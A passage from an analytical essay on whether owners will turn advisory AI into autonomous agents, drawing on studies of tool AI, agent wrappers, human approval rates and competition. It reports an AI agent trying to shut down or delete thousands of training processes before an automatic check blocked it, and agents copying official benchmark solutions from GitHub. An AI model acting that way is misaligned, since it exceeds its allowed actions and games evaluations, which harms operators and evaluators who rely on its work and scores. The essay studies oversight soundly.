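He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality when the company checked less. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may not have been catching much. If so, dropping some of it was sensible, and premise 1 gains support. But these measures miss many defects, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. The study also covers only one enthusiastic company that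 set no limit on spending on AI tools, so other firms may have had different results.

The company also used AI as a reviewer, an alternative to human review that early writers seldom considered. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, and late in the study the company began to approve some automatically. An owner who removes the human reviewer can still have a second AI check the first. The second AI can read a proposal in seconds for very little money, so a person is worth employing only if they catch errors that it would miss. This makes premise 1 easier to satisfy than in the illustration, where the only choice was between a human reviewer and none.

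### From written code to finished software

Human review can limit what an owner gains from AI even when the AI does its part extremely well. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and compared what happened at successive stages of the work.

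Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or recorded changes, by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of finished releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

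They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The number measures how easily more of one can replace the other, and anything below 1 means that the two mostly need each other. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that finished software depends equally on code, X, and human work, H:

Output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code (X) and human work (H) both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output to about 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. The owner of an AI that writes code would soon gain far more from reducing the work of the people downstream than from making the AI write faster.

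Demirer and colleagues' results support premise 1 less strongly than they first appear to. An owner could relieve the people by letting the AI act without them, but besides approving its work, they also test the product, decide whether it is ready and work out what customers want. An AI that could do all of this would also be more capable, and the results can't separate the gain from greater capability from the gain from dropping approval.

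The figures also do not cover AI that releases software by itself. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate the effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The fairest comparison is therefore between the 140 per cent increase in commits and the 30 per cent increase in releases, since both come from tools that work with a developer present.

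More releases may not be worth much anyway. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large online software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall since the middle of 2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where a quicker release might save money at once. In the app stores, though, developers seem closer to the haulier with 200 deliveries a day than to the owner who always has another decision waiting. Removing the reviewer would let them publish sooner but wouldn't bring them more users.

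## Whether acting makes a system more capable

Gwern's 2016 essay, which he has since revised, drops the assumption that the adviser and the agent are equally able. If acting makes an AI more intelligent, as he claims, the first haulage firm, whose AI only advises, cannot catch up by hiring a night manager, because its AI will eventually find worse routes than its rival's.

### Learning to choose

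Gwern based his argument on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a reward based on how well it worked, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Developers can instead train a program on a fixed collection of examples, such as labelled photographs, until it correctly predicts the labels of new ones. A tool AI, as Gwern uses the term, learns only from fixed examples.

He then went through the choices that arise when a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, learns and answers questions:

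- which parts of a question to concentrate on, and how long to keep working on it
- which examples to study next, and how much to change after each mistake
- which new data to ask for
- how large the network should be, and how to arrange its parts
- what to do in the outside world, such as how to move a robot arm

Gwern counts these as actions and argues that a system that learns to make such choices will do better than one that follows a fixed rule. For instance, a program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn much more from a second cat than from a hundredth dog. If it can choose its next photograph, it will learn faster than a program that takes photographs in whatever order they come.

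Gwern also offers a "trivial proof". An agent can always choose to only answer questions, which makes it as good as a tool, and it can do better by acting whenever that helps. The best agent is therefore at least as intelligent as the best tool. Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, which weakens the proof considerably. The proof is about the best possible agent, but an owner can only buy one that somebody has managed to train, and a program with more choices to learn has more ways to go wrong. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, can need far more computing power and sometimes need more data, but he expects their better results to make up for this eventually.

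His most persuasive evidence concerns gaps in recorded data. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so a program that learns only from their records has no examples of what happens after one. Go programs trained only on human games could respond badly to strategies so poor that no human would have tried them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo was first trained to predict the moves of human players. It then played against itself, reached positions missing from the human games, and improved from professional to superhuman strength.

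### Finding a limit among 1,000 crates

Suppose a haulier has 1,000 crates lined up from lightest to heaviest and wants to find the heaviest one that a lorry's tail lift can raise. A program that learns from tests on randomly picked crates can't be certain of the answer until the tests have included both the heaviest crate the lift can raise and the next one up. In a random order, the later of two particular crates comes about two-thirds of the way through on average, so this takes about 667 tests.

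A program that chooses its tests can start with crate 500. If the lift raises it, the answer is in the heavier half, and if not, it is in the lighter half. Each further test halves the range, and after 10 tests only one crate is left. With a million crates, 20 chosen tests would find the answer, compared with about 667,000 random ones.

More generally, the number of tests needed to find the limit to within a fraction ε of the line is proportional to 1/ε if the tests are random, but only to log(1/ε) if they are chosen. Gwern takes this result from Burr Settles's 2010 survey of active learning, the study of programs that choose their own data.

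The saving is so large because the crates are in order, so each test also shows the result for many other crates. A haulier looking for hidden cracks would learn nothing about the other crates from testing one, and would have to test all 1,000 whatever the order. Most real problems fall between these two cases.

### Choosing a test and carrying it out

The AI could get this benefit without operating the lift. It could display "test crate 500", wait for a worker to try it, and then display the next number. If each test took the worker 15 minutes, the search would last two and a half hours, but it would still need only 10 tests. Putting the AI in charge of the lift would save some of the waiting that human approval ordinarily involves, but the AI would learn no more from each test.

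The program could also request several tests at once. If it requests tests of nine evenly spaced crates, the results narrow 1,000 possibilities to 100. Two more rounds of nine narrow them to 10 and then to one, so the worker receives only three requests, for 27 tests in all. The worker can also refuse a request after reading it, which is useful if crate 500 is heavy enough to break the lift.

The main weakness of Gwern's essay as an argument for autonomy is that most of his examples are choices made inside a computer, whereas the first haulage firm has to decide whether its AI should book lorries. Attention, for example, is a technique that lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, and it is now standard in language models, including those that only answer questions. Karnofsky's definition of a tool allows attention, because it restricts only what happens after the calculation.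 A tool in his sense could make nearly every internal choice on Gwern's list.

Gwern anticipated something like this objection. He wrote that no hard boundary separates a program from its environment, only layers running from the program's core to the far end of the world, and that the more of them a program can model and control, the more it can do. That may be true, but an owner can still draw a boundary, for example by leaving the computer off the network. The layers also differ enormously in their benefits and risks. Attention makes a program better at translation, but that is no evidence that a bank account would improve it further.

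Acting in the world helps learning most when a program needs very many attempts, each depending on the last, and nobody can simulate them. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip. Random movements hardly ever produce a successful grip, so the program has to try its best guess, improve it and try again. If a person spent one minute approving each of a million attempts, the training would take nearly two years. AlphaGo also needed an enormous number of attempts, but it could make them in simulation because the rules of Go are completely known.

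An adviser can also learn from what happens when people follow its advice. Google Maps only displays routes, but drivers take them, the traffic changes, and Google collects the results. Gwern suggests that Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, may really be a "secret agent". He also describes how YouTube moved beyond predicting which video a viewer would watch next and began using reinforcement learning to choose its recommendations. One of the developers said in 2019 that this was YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because the system could lead viewers towards something new.

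YouTube's system improved through feedback while viewers still decided what to click. But its training rewarded it for changing what people did, which Karnofsky's tool was supposed to have no reason to do. Gwern's argument therefore weakens the case for tool AI more than the case for boxed AI. The owner of a boxed system can train it by reinforcement learning and still keep it off the network, but then depends on that confinement for safety.

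### Drexler's services and Barak's forklift

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing range of services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a document, designing a circuit or developing new services. Reinforcement learning and automated design could improve every service, much as Gwern predicted, but this would happen during research and development. The customer would receive a product with a limited task, time and budget.

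Drexler accepted that some AI services would act, but argued that nobody needed a single general agent with long-range goals of its own to get the benefits of advanced AI. Gwern summarises Drexler's report as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

One difficulty with Drexler's model is that somebody has to coordinate the services, since a haulage firm's routes, prices and bookings must agree with one another. If a manager does this, the delays return, and if another service does it, that service has a good deal of power. Its task could still be bounded, such as completing tomorrow's deliveries within a budget, but the second haulage firm's AI has never had more than a bounded task either. Drexler's model is thus a better answer to people who fear an AI with its own purposes than to people who think a firm must let its AI act.

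His expectation of specialised systems has proved less accurate, since developers found that one large model trained on text from every field could do many jobs that had each required a separate program. In 2023 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, based his own reply to Gwern on these large models. He argued that nearly all of a chatbot's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge fixed body of text. He did not dispute that people would build agents or that agents would be useful.

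Barak compared the pretrained model to a forklift truck, and whatever turns it into a helpful assistant or a share-trading agent to a light attachment. He estimated that pretraining used 99.9 per cent of the computing that went into a chatbot of the time. He thought this division of labour was hard to avoid, because pretraining involves so many small adjustments that a developer could not wait for an action and a reward before each one. Prediction also provides a correction at every word, whereas the reward for a 5,000-word answer may be a single "right" or "wrong".

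If Barak is right, both haulage firms can start from the same pretrained model, and premise 1's assumption of equal ability is realistic. The second firm gains by letting the model act, but the model's ability didn't come from acting. However, his figure measures computing, and a small amount of further training might still greatly change what a model can do.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a highly capable system with no agency. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and affordances (the ability to affect the world), and argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and would only estimate probabilities.

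The system would have two parts. A world model generates possible explanations of the available data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those explanations, giving more weight to simple ones that fit the data well. Suppose two explanations of a lorry's rattling engine have equal weight. Under one, the lorry will certainly finish its journey, and under the other, it has a 40 per cent chance of breaking down. The system should report a 20 per cent chance of a breakdown, whereas an ordinary neural network might settle on one explanation and be overconfident.

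Bengio and his co-authors draw a different lesson from AlphaGo than Gwern does. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, and AlphaGo could use them to generate far more games than people had ever recorded. They hope that a Scientist AI could similarly learn a compact description of how the world works and then generate its own practice questions, without acting in the world. They acknowledge, however, that methods of this kind have generally done less well when a program has to learn the rules for itself, as a Scientist AI would.

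They also keep much of the benefit of choosing data, because the system would propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories and people would carry them out. They allow reinforcement learning to tune the training settings, as long as everything happens inside the computer and the data stay fixed. In effect, they accept most of the internal choices Gwern describes but reject the external ones.

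*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is a research plan that lists several limits. Researchers had tried the proposed methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to generate. Users could turn the finished system into an agent. Goals might also emerge by accident, which the plan describes as unlikely but in need of more research.

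A reader commenting on a LessWrong summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The reader argued that a program trained to classify chess moves by quality would become a chess player as soon as people relabelled its outputs as moves. Someone else replied that the danger depends on training. A system rewarded over several years for a company's share price would almost certainly become a powerful agent, while one trained only on the accuracy of its outputs, with no reward for their effects, would be much less likely to. On this view, agency is a matter of degree, and an owner has to decide how much to accept for a given gain in ability.

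A follow-up in July 2026 tried to make the safety claim precise. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training never reward the system for what happens after people use its answers. They then prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

Chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, the network's settings are random. R is the largest share of dangerous systems among random ones that make errors of similar overall size, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous system would be at most one in 1,000. These numbers are invented, because nobody can yet calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for expecting both to be small, but the theorem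 doesn't prove this.

The follow-up also addresses the worry that a system without agency would lose to more active rivals. Bengio and colleagues answer that the predictor can be part of a larger system that does act. Ordinary program code, which people can inspect, would search databases or run simulations, and the predictor would estimate whether each step was likely to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch while a Scientist AI forecasts the consequences. Bengio and colleagues reasonably answer Gwern's claim about intelligence, but they concede his economic claim that people will want something that acts.

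It is still uncertain whether the predictor would be as capable as its rivals. The follow-up is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work. Its accuracy results assume ever more data and computing power, and it specifies what the method for preparing data must achieve but doesn't provide a finished one. Its ban on rewards for consequences also rules out the kind of feedback that improved YouTube's recommendations.

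### What reinforcement learning has added to language models

Language models gained many abilities from prediction alone. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict text, but it could translate, summarise and write simple programs. Gwern later remarked on how well it could also play the part of an agent by continuing text in which agents appear. Many of the largest gains in capability since late 2024 have come from adding reinforcement learning, and several studies have tried to work out what it contributes.

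In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a pretrained model further on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding correct answers. On the 2024 edition of a difficult American school mathematics competition, the model's score on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training for R1, the product based on this work, at about $294,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for the pretrained model. Barak was right that prediction used most of the resources, but the extra training greatly improved the model's performance for about a twentieth of the total cost.

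In that training, the model wrote text and a program checked its answers, so the model did not act in the world. DeepSeek's owner could restrict the improved model's access to the outside world and keep all of the improvement.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models with and without this training, giving them many attempts at each problem. The models with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems.

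For example, suppose a pretrained model solves a certain problem 2 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60 per cent. The trained model is thirty times as likely to succeed at the first attempt. But given 200 attempts, the original model has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so it could already solve the problem. The improvement is still useful, because a haulier who receives 200 delivery plans has to find a good one, which may be hard to recognise.

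Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can do more. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for longer and on more varied problems, and reported in 2025 that it solved some problems the original model had failed at every attempt. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue published an experiment with artificial reasoning problems, which let them control what their models had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning produced new ability when the problems were slightly too hard for the pretrained model. It could also carry a skill over to a new setting if pretraining had included at least a few examples of that setting. These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, where the balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning may be different. That balance has certainly shifted since Barak wrote. In July 2025, xAI described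 the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as at the scale of pretraining.

Using tools brings a model closer to acting. Jiazhan Feng and colleagues at ByteDance trained a model to write and run short programs while solving mathematics problems. It scored 67 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition after 400 steps of reinforcement learning, while a version that could only write text scored 40 per cent after 1,080 steps. Part of the difference may come from examples of tool use that the first model was trained on beforehand. The result still supports Gwern's claim that a system does better when it can try things and see what happens, but the programs ran in a sealed test environment, which the owner of an advisory AI could provide just as easily.

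Reinforcement learning from real users doesn't require autonomy. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it had trained its suggestion model on whether programmers accepted the model's suggestions. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Programmers still had to accept each suggestion before it entered the code.

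An agent is most likely to learn more than an advisory AI from long jobs in the real world, where each step depends on how people responded to the last. Developers can simulate a booking system more easily than an angry customer. If the second haulage firm's AI acts on 600 plans an hour while the first firm's manager approves 60, the second firm collects ten times as much experience. But most of those bookings will be routine, and as with the crates, 10 well-chosen cases may teach an AI more than several hundred ordinary ones.

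## How easily an adviser can be turned into an agent

According to Premise 2, if the first haulage firm decides that advice is no longer enough, it can easily let its AI act. The firm would need code to connect the AI to the world, the AI would have to be reliable enough to leave alone, and the owner would have to overcome any reluctance to leave it alone. Early writers mostly argued about the code and the reluctance.

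### Karnofsky's program and Tallinn's loop

The emails in Karnofsky and Tallinn include a short program that Karnofsky wrote on 18 May 2011 to show how his "Google Maps AGI" might work. In words, it does the following:

1. Build a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, from the user's request.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score the predicted outcome.
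4. Remember the action if it scores higher than all the earlier ones.
5. When no actions are left, report the best.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction in step 2 required anything beyond what people and computers could already do.

A programmer can make this program act by changing "report" in step 5 to "carry out". The program then acts once and stops. To pursue a goal over time, it must also add the results to its data and return to step 2. The first haulage firm's AI would send its bookings to the booking system instead of the manager's screen, check which lorries had left, and plan again.

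Tallinn had described such a loop five days before Karnofsky sent the sketch. He warned that somebody might connect an oracle to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, either knowingly or because of a bug. In his example, the master program keeps asking the oracle which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The oracle only answers questions, but the master program does the damage by sending the packets. A master program could also ask for improvements to the oracle's code and install them.

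On 25 May, Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to add a main loop of this kind to Karnofsky's system. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely". His uncertainty was about what the system could achieve, not about the programming. He thought that a system able only to send data might achieve less than a healthy person with plenty of money, though he considered the arguments that it would find a way around this limit probably correct.

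Karnofsky's own case for tool AI supports Tallinn here. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that a tool-AGI was possible if programmers could separate the last step from the calculation, as they can in most software. But programmers could then change that step to turn a tool into an agent as well as the reverse, and one commenter observed that, by Karnofsky's own account, turning a tool into an agent would be relatively easy. The stronger his argument that an AGI could be a tool, the less work it would probably take to convert one into an agent.

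The sketch leaves out some of the work. A manager can act on "Send a replacement lorry", knowing which supplier to ring and how to pay, but a booking system needs an exact instruction, an account and a password. Somebody has to supply these before step 5 can carry out anything.

### Trust as a reason to let software act

Karnofsky had claimed that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting". By 26 May he had mostly stopped arguing that such a step would be hard, at least for an AGI, so his position came to depend on its not being tempting. On 21 June he predicted that developers would use an early AGI in whatever ways were clearly safe. They might ask it how to improve itself and then consider its suggestions, or let specialised programs run in loops to improve particular parts. He did not expect them to give it an open-ended task with full authority to intervene in the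 world, which fit his view that people let software act only when they are very confident that it is safe.

The systems administrator who joined the discussion in 2012 also let scripts act only after they had proved reliable. But the administrator automated only processes they already understood and no longer wanted to do by hand, and thought no administrator would want a program that improved itself. An owner will want an AGI mainly for problems that people understand less well.

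Karnofsky treated people's confidence as a fairly good sign that the step was safe, but the administrator, who still got surprises, disagreed.

Simple arithmetic supports the administrator. Suppose the manager of the first haulage firm checks 300 of the AI's bookings and finds nothing wrong. If the AI gets 0.5 per cent of its decisions wrong, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of a clean record is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent, so the manager could easily feel confident and be mistaken. To be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is below p, someone needs to see about 3/p decisions without an error. For a rate below 0.01 per cent, the manager would have to check about 30,000 bookings, which would take 150 days at 200 a day. Even then, the firm would learn only about bookings like the ones the manager had checked.

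### Putting a chat model in a loop

The first popular chat models behaved much as Karnofsky had expected. They answered a question and then did nothing until the user wrote again. A participant in one online discussion was surprised that such intelligent systems had so little agency, and complained that theorists of AI risk had not predicted this.

Other people were already turning language models into agents. Somebody reportedly connected GPT-3 to a computer's command line within weeks of its release in June 2020. In the spring of 2023, two programs called Auto-GPT and BabyAGI became famous for doing much the same with GPT-4 and similar models. The user gave a goal, and the program prompted the model to divide it into tasks, had the model attempt the next task, stored the result and prompted it again. This was Tallinn's master program with a chat model in place of the oracle, and it needed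 very little code.

A wrapper is software that surrounds a model, gives it instructions and tools, passes on its commands and returns the results. Language models suit wrappers because computers accept commands as text, so the same line can be advice to a person or an instruction to a machine. Writing an adviser's output only for people might not prevent its conversion into an agent, because a second model could translate that output into commands.

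The early wrappers worked badly. They repeated themselves, lost track of the goal and ran up large bills. In November 2023, Grégoire Mialon and colleagues published GAIA, a test whose questions require tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Auto-GPT, running on GPT-4, answered about 14 per cent of the easiest questions, fewer than 1 per cent of the harder ones and none of the hardest. GPT-4 without the wrapper answered about 9 per cent of the easiest and 3 per cent of the harder ones, so the wrapper improved results slightly on the easiest questions and worsened them on the harder ones. People answered 92 per cent of all the questions.

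Errors build up when nobody checks each step. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of completing a 20-step job. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is about 82 per cent. A person who reads every step can catch a mistake before the next step builds on it, so a model can be a useful adviser long before it is a usable agent. Turning a 2023 chat model into an agent was easy only if the owner could tolerate the agent failing.

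### The wrapper's share and the model's share

Developers could try to improve on this by building a better wrapper or training a better model. Most of the measurements come from programming. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, selected and checked by people. A solution counts only if it passes the tests.

The wrapper made a large difference with older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collected results for OpenAI's GPT-4o that ranged from 23.2 per cent in a wrapper called SWE-agent to 38.8 per cent in one called Agentless. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of such systems, Agentless runs once through a set series of stages, while SWE-agent lets the model try something, see what happens and try again. GPT-4o apparently did better when the wrapper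 left less for it to decide.

Developers then trained models on long tasks with tools, mainly through reinforcement learning, and elaborate wrappers soon became less important. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent had solved 65 per cent of the benchmark's problems with 100 lines of Python. The program lets the model write a command, runs it, shows the model the result and repeats. It used Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic had reported a score of about 70 per cent for that model using its own wrapper. In the survey's results, mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 across three wrappers ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, and part of that range may come from differences between the two models.

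These comparisons use scores that different groups reported, often from a single run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran a more careful experiment. They put seven models in three wrappers: mini-SWE-agent and two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. They also repeated runs without changing anything, to see how much scores vary by chance. The following results are for the 45 hardest problems, with a range where they ran a combination more than once and the scores differed:

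| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10–11 | 13–15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23–24 | 20–21 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36–37 | 37 | 38 |

Liu and Han found that changing the model could more than triple the score, while changing the wrapper usually moved it by a few problems in no consistent direction. Switching wrappers typically changed the outcome on 13 per cent of the hard problems, and so did rerunning the same wrapper. On 447 other problems, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in eight of twelve comparisons between wrappers.

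Other tests mostly agree. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three wrappers on 642 problems. The choice of problem explained 32 per cent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 per cent and the wrapper 0.3 per cent. The model's share would probably have been larger if the three models had differed more in ability. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared four models in mini-SWE-agent and in three fuller wrappers. No model scored higher in a fuller wrapper than in mini-SWE-agent, and the largest drop was 29.3 percentage points.

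All of these wrappers contain a loop, so the experiments show that developers gain little by adding to a simple loop, but do not measure what the loop itself contributes. They also do not isolate the effect of training for tool use, since models also differ in size and in what they learned from text. DeepSWE, a 2025 project, provides a narrower comparison. It trained one existing model, Qwen3-32B, with reinforcement learning on software problems, and the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 23 to 42 per cent.

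Training can also make a model dependent on a particular wrapper. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one wrapper lost up to 29 percentage points in another. To avoid this problem, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used a new minimal wrapper that could not have been part of any model's training. The code for conversion is short, but an owner who connects the wrapper poorly can lower the score even more. In another study that Liu and Han cite, one wrapper scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal link to the test and 73.4 per cent with a complete one.

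Wrappers affect running costs much more than success rates. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three wrappers on 50 problems. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the most expensive wrapper used about 40 times as many tokens (the pieces of text developers charge for) per solved problem as the cheapest. One wrapper tended to stop when it was stuck, while another more often submitted a plausible but wrong answer. The haulage firm would much prefer the first kind of failure, because a manager can deal with a missing booking more easily than a false one.

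### How often programmers stop approving

Users of coding agents must repeatedly decide whether to require human approval. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent.

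Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, which is roughly the gradual handover that Karnofsky predicted. But approval was the default, so some users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start and only later found the setting that allowed it.

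In the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the model worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust or better habits accounted for part of it. Anthropic concluded that users were giving models less freedom than the models could handle. But Anthropic sells the models, so a cautious owner would want someone else to establish how much freedom they can handle.

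Later figures suggest that the approval itself is a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent showed them. Apparently they read and judged the plans but clicked through individual commands. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to display a plan, so this is some evidence that people can use such a display well. A haulage manager might likewise study tomorrow's schedule carefully and then approve 200 separate bookings without reading them.

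Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than real users, since they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for a replacement for human approval. Its records of the settings people actually used are stronger evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run practically any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off.

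In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers so that new sessions no longer ask them to approve each action. An automatic check now allows most actions and blocks those it classes as risky. These users no longer have to change a setting to turn the system into an agent, but they do have to change one if they want to keep approving each action. Large organisations initially had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

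It is unclear whether this trust is deserved. Anthropic reported that none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models through hidden instructions had succeeded in the new mode. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of such tools, would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem, but he had predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers had grown used to damaged seals because several flights had returned safely with them. A record without successful attacks can likewise give people unwarranted confidence in coding agents.

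Agents with good records still produce the surprises the administrator described. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and delete others that were training models, but the automatic check stopped it. When Liu and Han gave agents access to the web in their early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official solution from GitHub in 71 per cent of their attempts. The agents could solve many of the problems without it, but an owner could not have predicted from their scores what they would do with a new kind of access.

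### Which costs fell

Tallinn was right that the code is simple, since the loop was trivial in 2011 and 100 lines were enough to run a capable agent in 2025. He was much less right about models that developers had built only to answer questions. The 2023 wrappers failed because such models were not reliable over many steps, and making them reliable took about two years of further research and expensive training. Firms that rent the trained models do not have to repeat this work.

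Premise 2 therefore depends on which adviser the owner has. If the adviser runs on a current model, the owner may only need to choose different software to turn it into an agent. *Inside the Scaffold* describes one coding system in which the user drives each step and another in which the model does, and both can use the same model. An owner whose adviser was never trained to use tools can't convert it as easily, but can often replace it with one that was.

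Karnofsky's prediction about willingness has been least accurate for programmers. Many reasonable people were tempted to let a coding agent act, and did so with less evidence than "very confident" suggests. They had some justification, because programmers can test a change before using it and can often undo it afterwards. A haulier can't undo the mistake when a refrigerated lorry has driven overnight to the wrong city. The haulier could connect a current model to its booking system within days, but would need about five months of error-free bookings to reach the confidence calculated earlier. It could also decide to let the model act before then.

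## Whether competition forces owners to remove the limits

A haulier may want five months of evidence before it lets its AI act, but it may not feel able to wait if a rival is already winning its customers. Premise 3 says that competition decides who wins, and premise 4 says that nothing stops the owners who switch to agents. Both are about owners, so testing an AI cannot settle them.

### A game for two firms

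Suppose, as an illustration with invented figures, that the two haulage firms share a market. Each firm decides whether its AI will only advise or will also act. Their monthly profits, in thousands of pounds, are as follows:

| | Second firm's AI advises | Second firm's AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| First firm's AI advises | 3 each | First earns 1, second earns 4 |
| First firm's AI acts | First earns 4, second earns 1 | 2 each |

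If the second firm's AI only advises, the first firm earns 4 by letting its own AI act and 3 by keeping it as an adviser. If the second firm's AI acts, the first firm earns 2 by doing the same and 1 by not. Acting is better by 1 in both cases, so the first firm doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. The second firm is in the same position, so both let their AIs act and earn 2, when they could have earned 3 by keeping them as advisers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Relying on advisers isn't an equilibrium in this game, because either firm gains by abandoning it, whereas Gwern described reliance on tool AIs as an unstable equilibrium.

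Profits fall when both AIs act because competition makes the firms pass their savings on in lower prices. Customers benefit from those prices, so an agreement between the hauliers to keep their AIs as advisers would look rather like price-fixing to customers. European Union law generally prohibits agreements between competitors that limit technical development, although it allows exceptions. Hauliers who wanted to keep their AIs as advisers for safety might have to ask a government to impose that limit.

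If a firm whose AI acts must pay an average of 2 a month for the damage the AI causes, advising becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. When the rival's AI advises, the firm earns 3 by advising and 2 by acting. When the rival's AI acts, the firm earns 1 by advising and nothing by acting. Both firms therefore advise and earn 3 each. Any cost above 1 would have this effect, since a firm gains only 1 by acting. But both firms must face the cost. If only the first firm is liable, it will advise and earn 1 while the second acts and earns 4.

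Hauliers also meet the same rivals every month, which gives them a reason to keep a promise. Suppose two firms agree to use their AIs only for advice, and if one catches the other cheating, it lets its own AI act from then on. The cheating firm earns 4 instead of 3 until its rival notices, and 2 instead of 3 afterwards. If the rival notices after one month, the cheating firm has lost its gain by the end of the second. If the rival takes a year to notice, the cheating firm stays ahead for almost two years. A firm could probably go unnoticed for a year if its manager still approved the AI's plans but had stopped reading them.

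Owners in the game are tempted to let their AIs act, but temptation alone doesn't satisfy premise 3, just as the £1 saving per delivery didn't. If only one firm uses its AI for advice, that firm still earns 1, so it can stay in business.

### The 2013 race model

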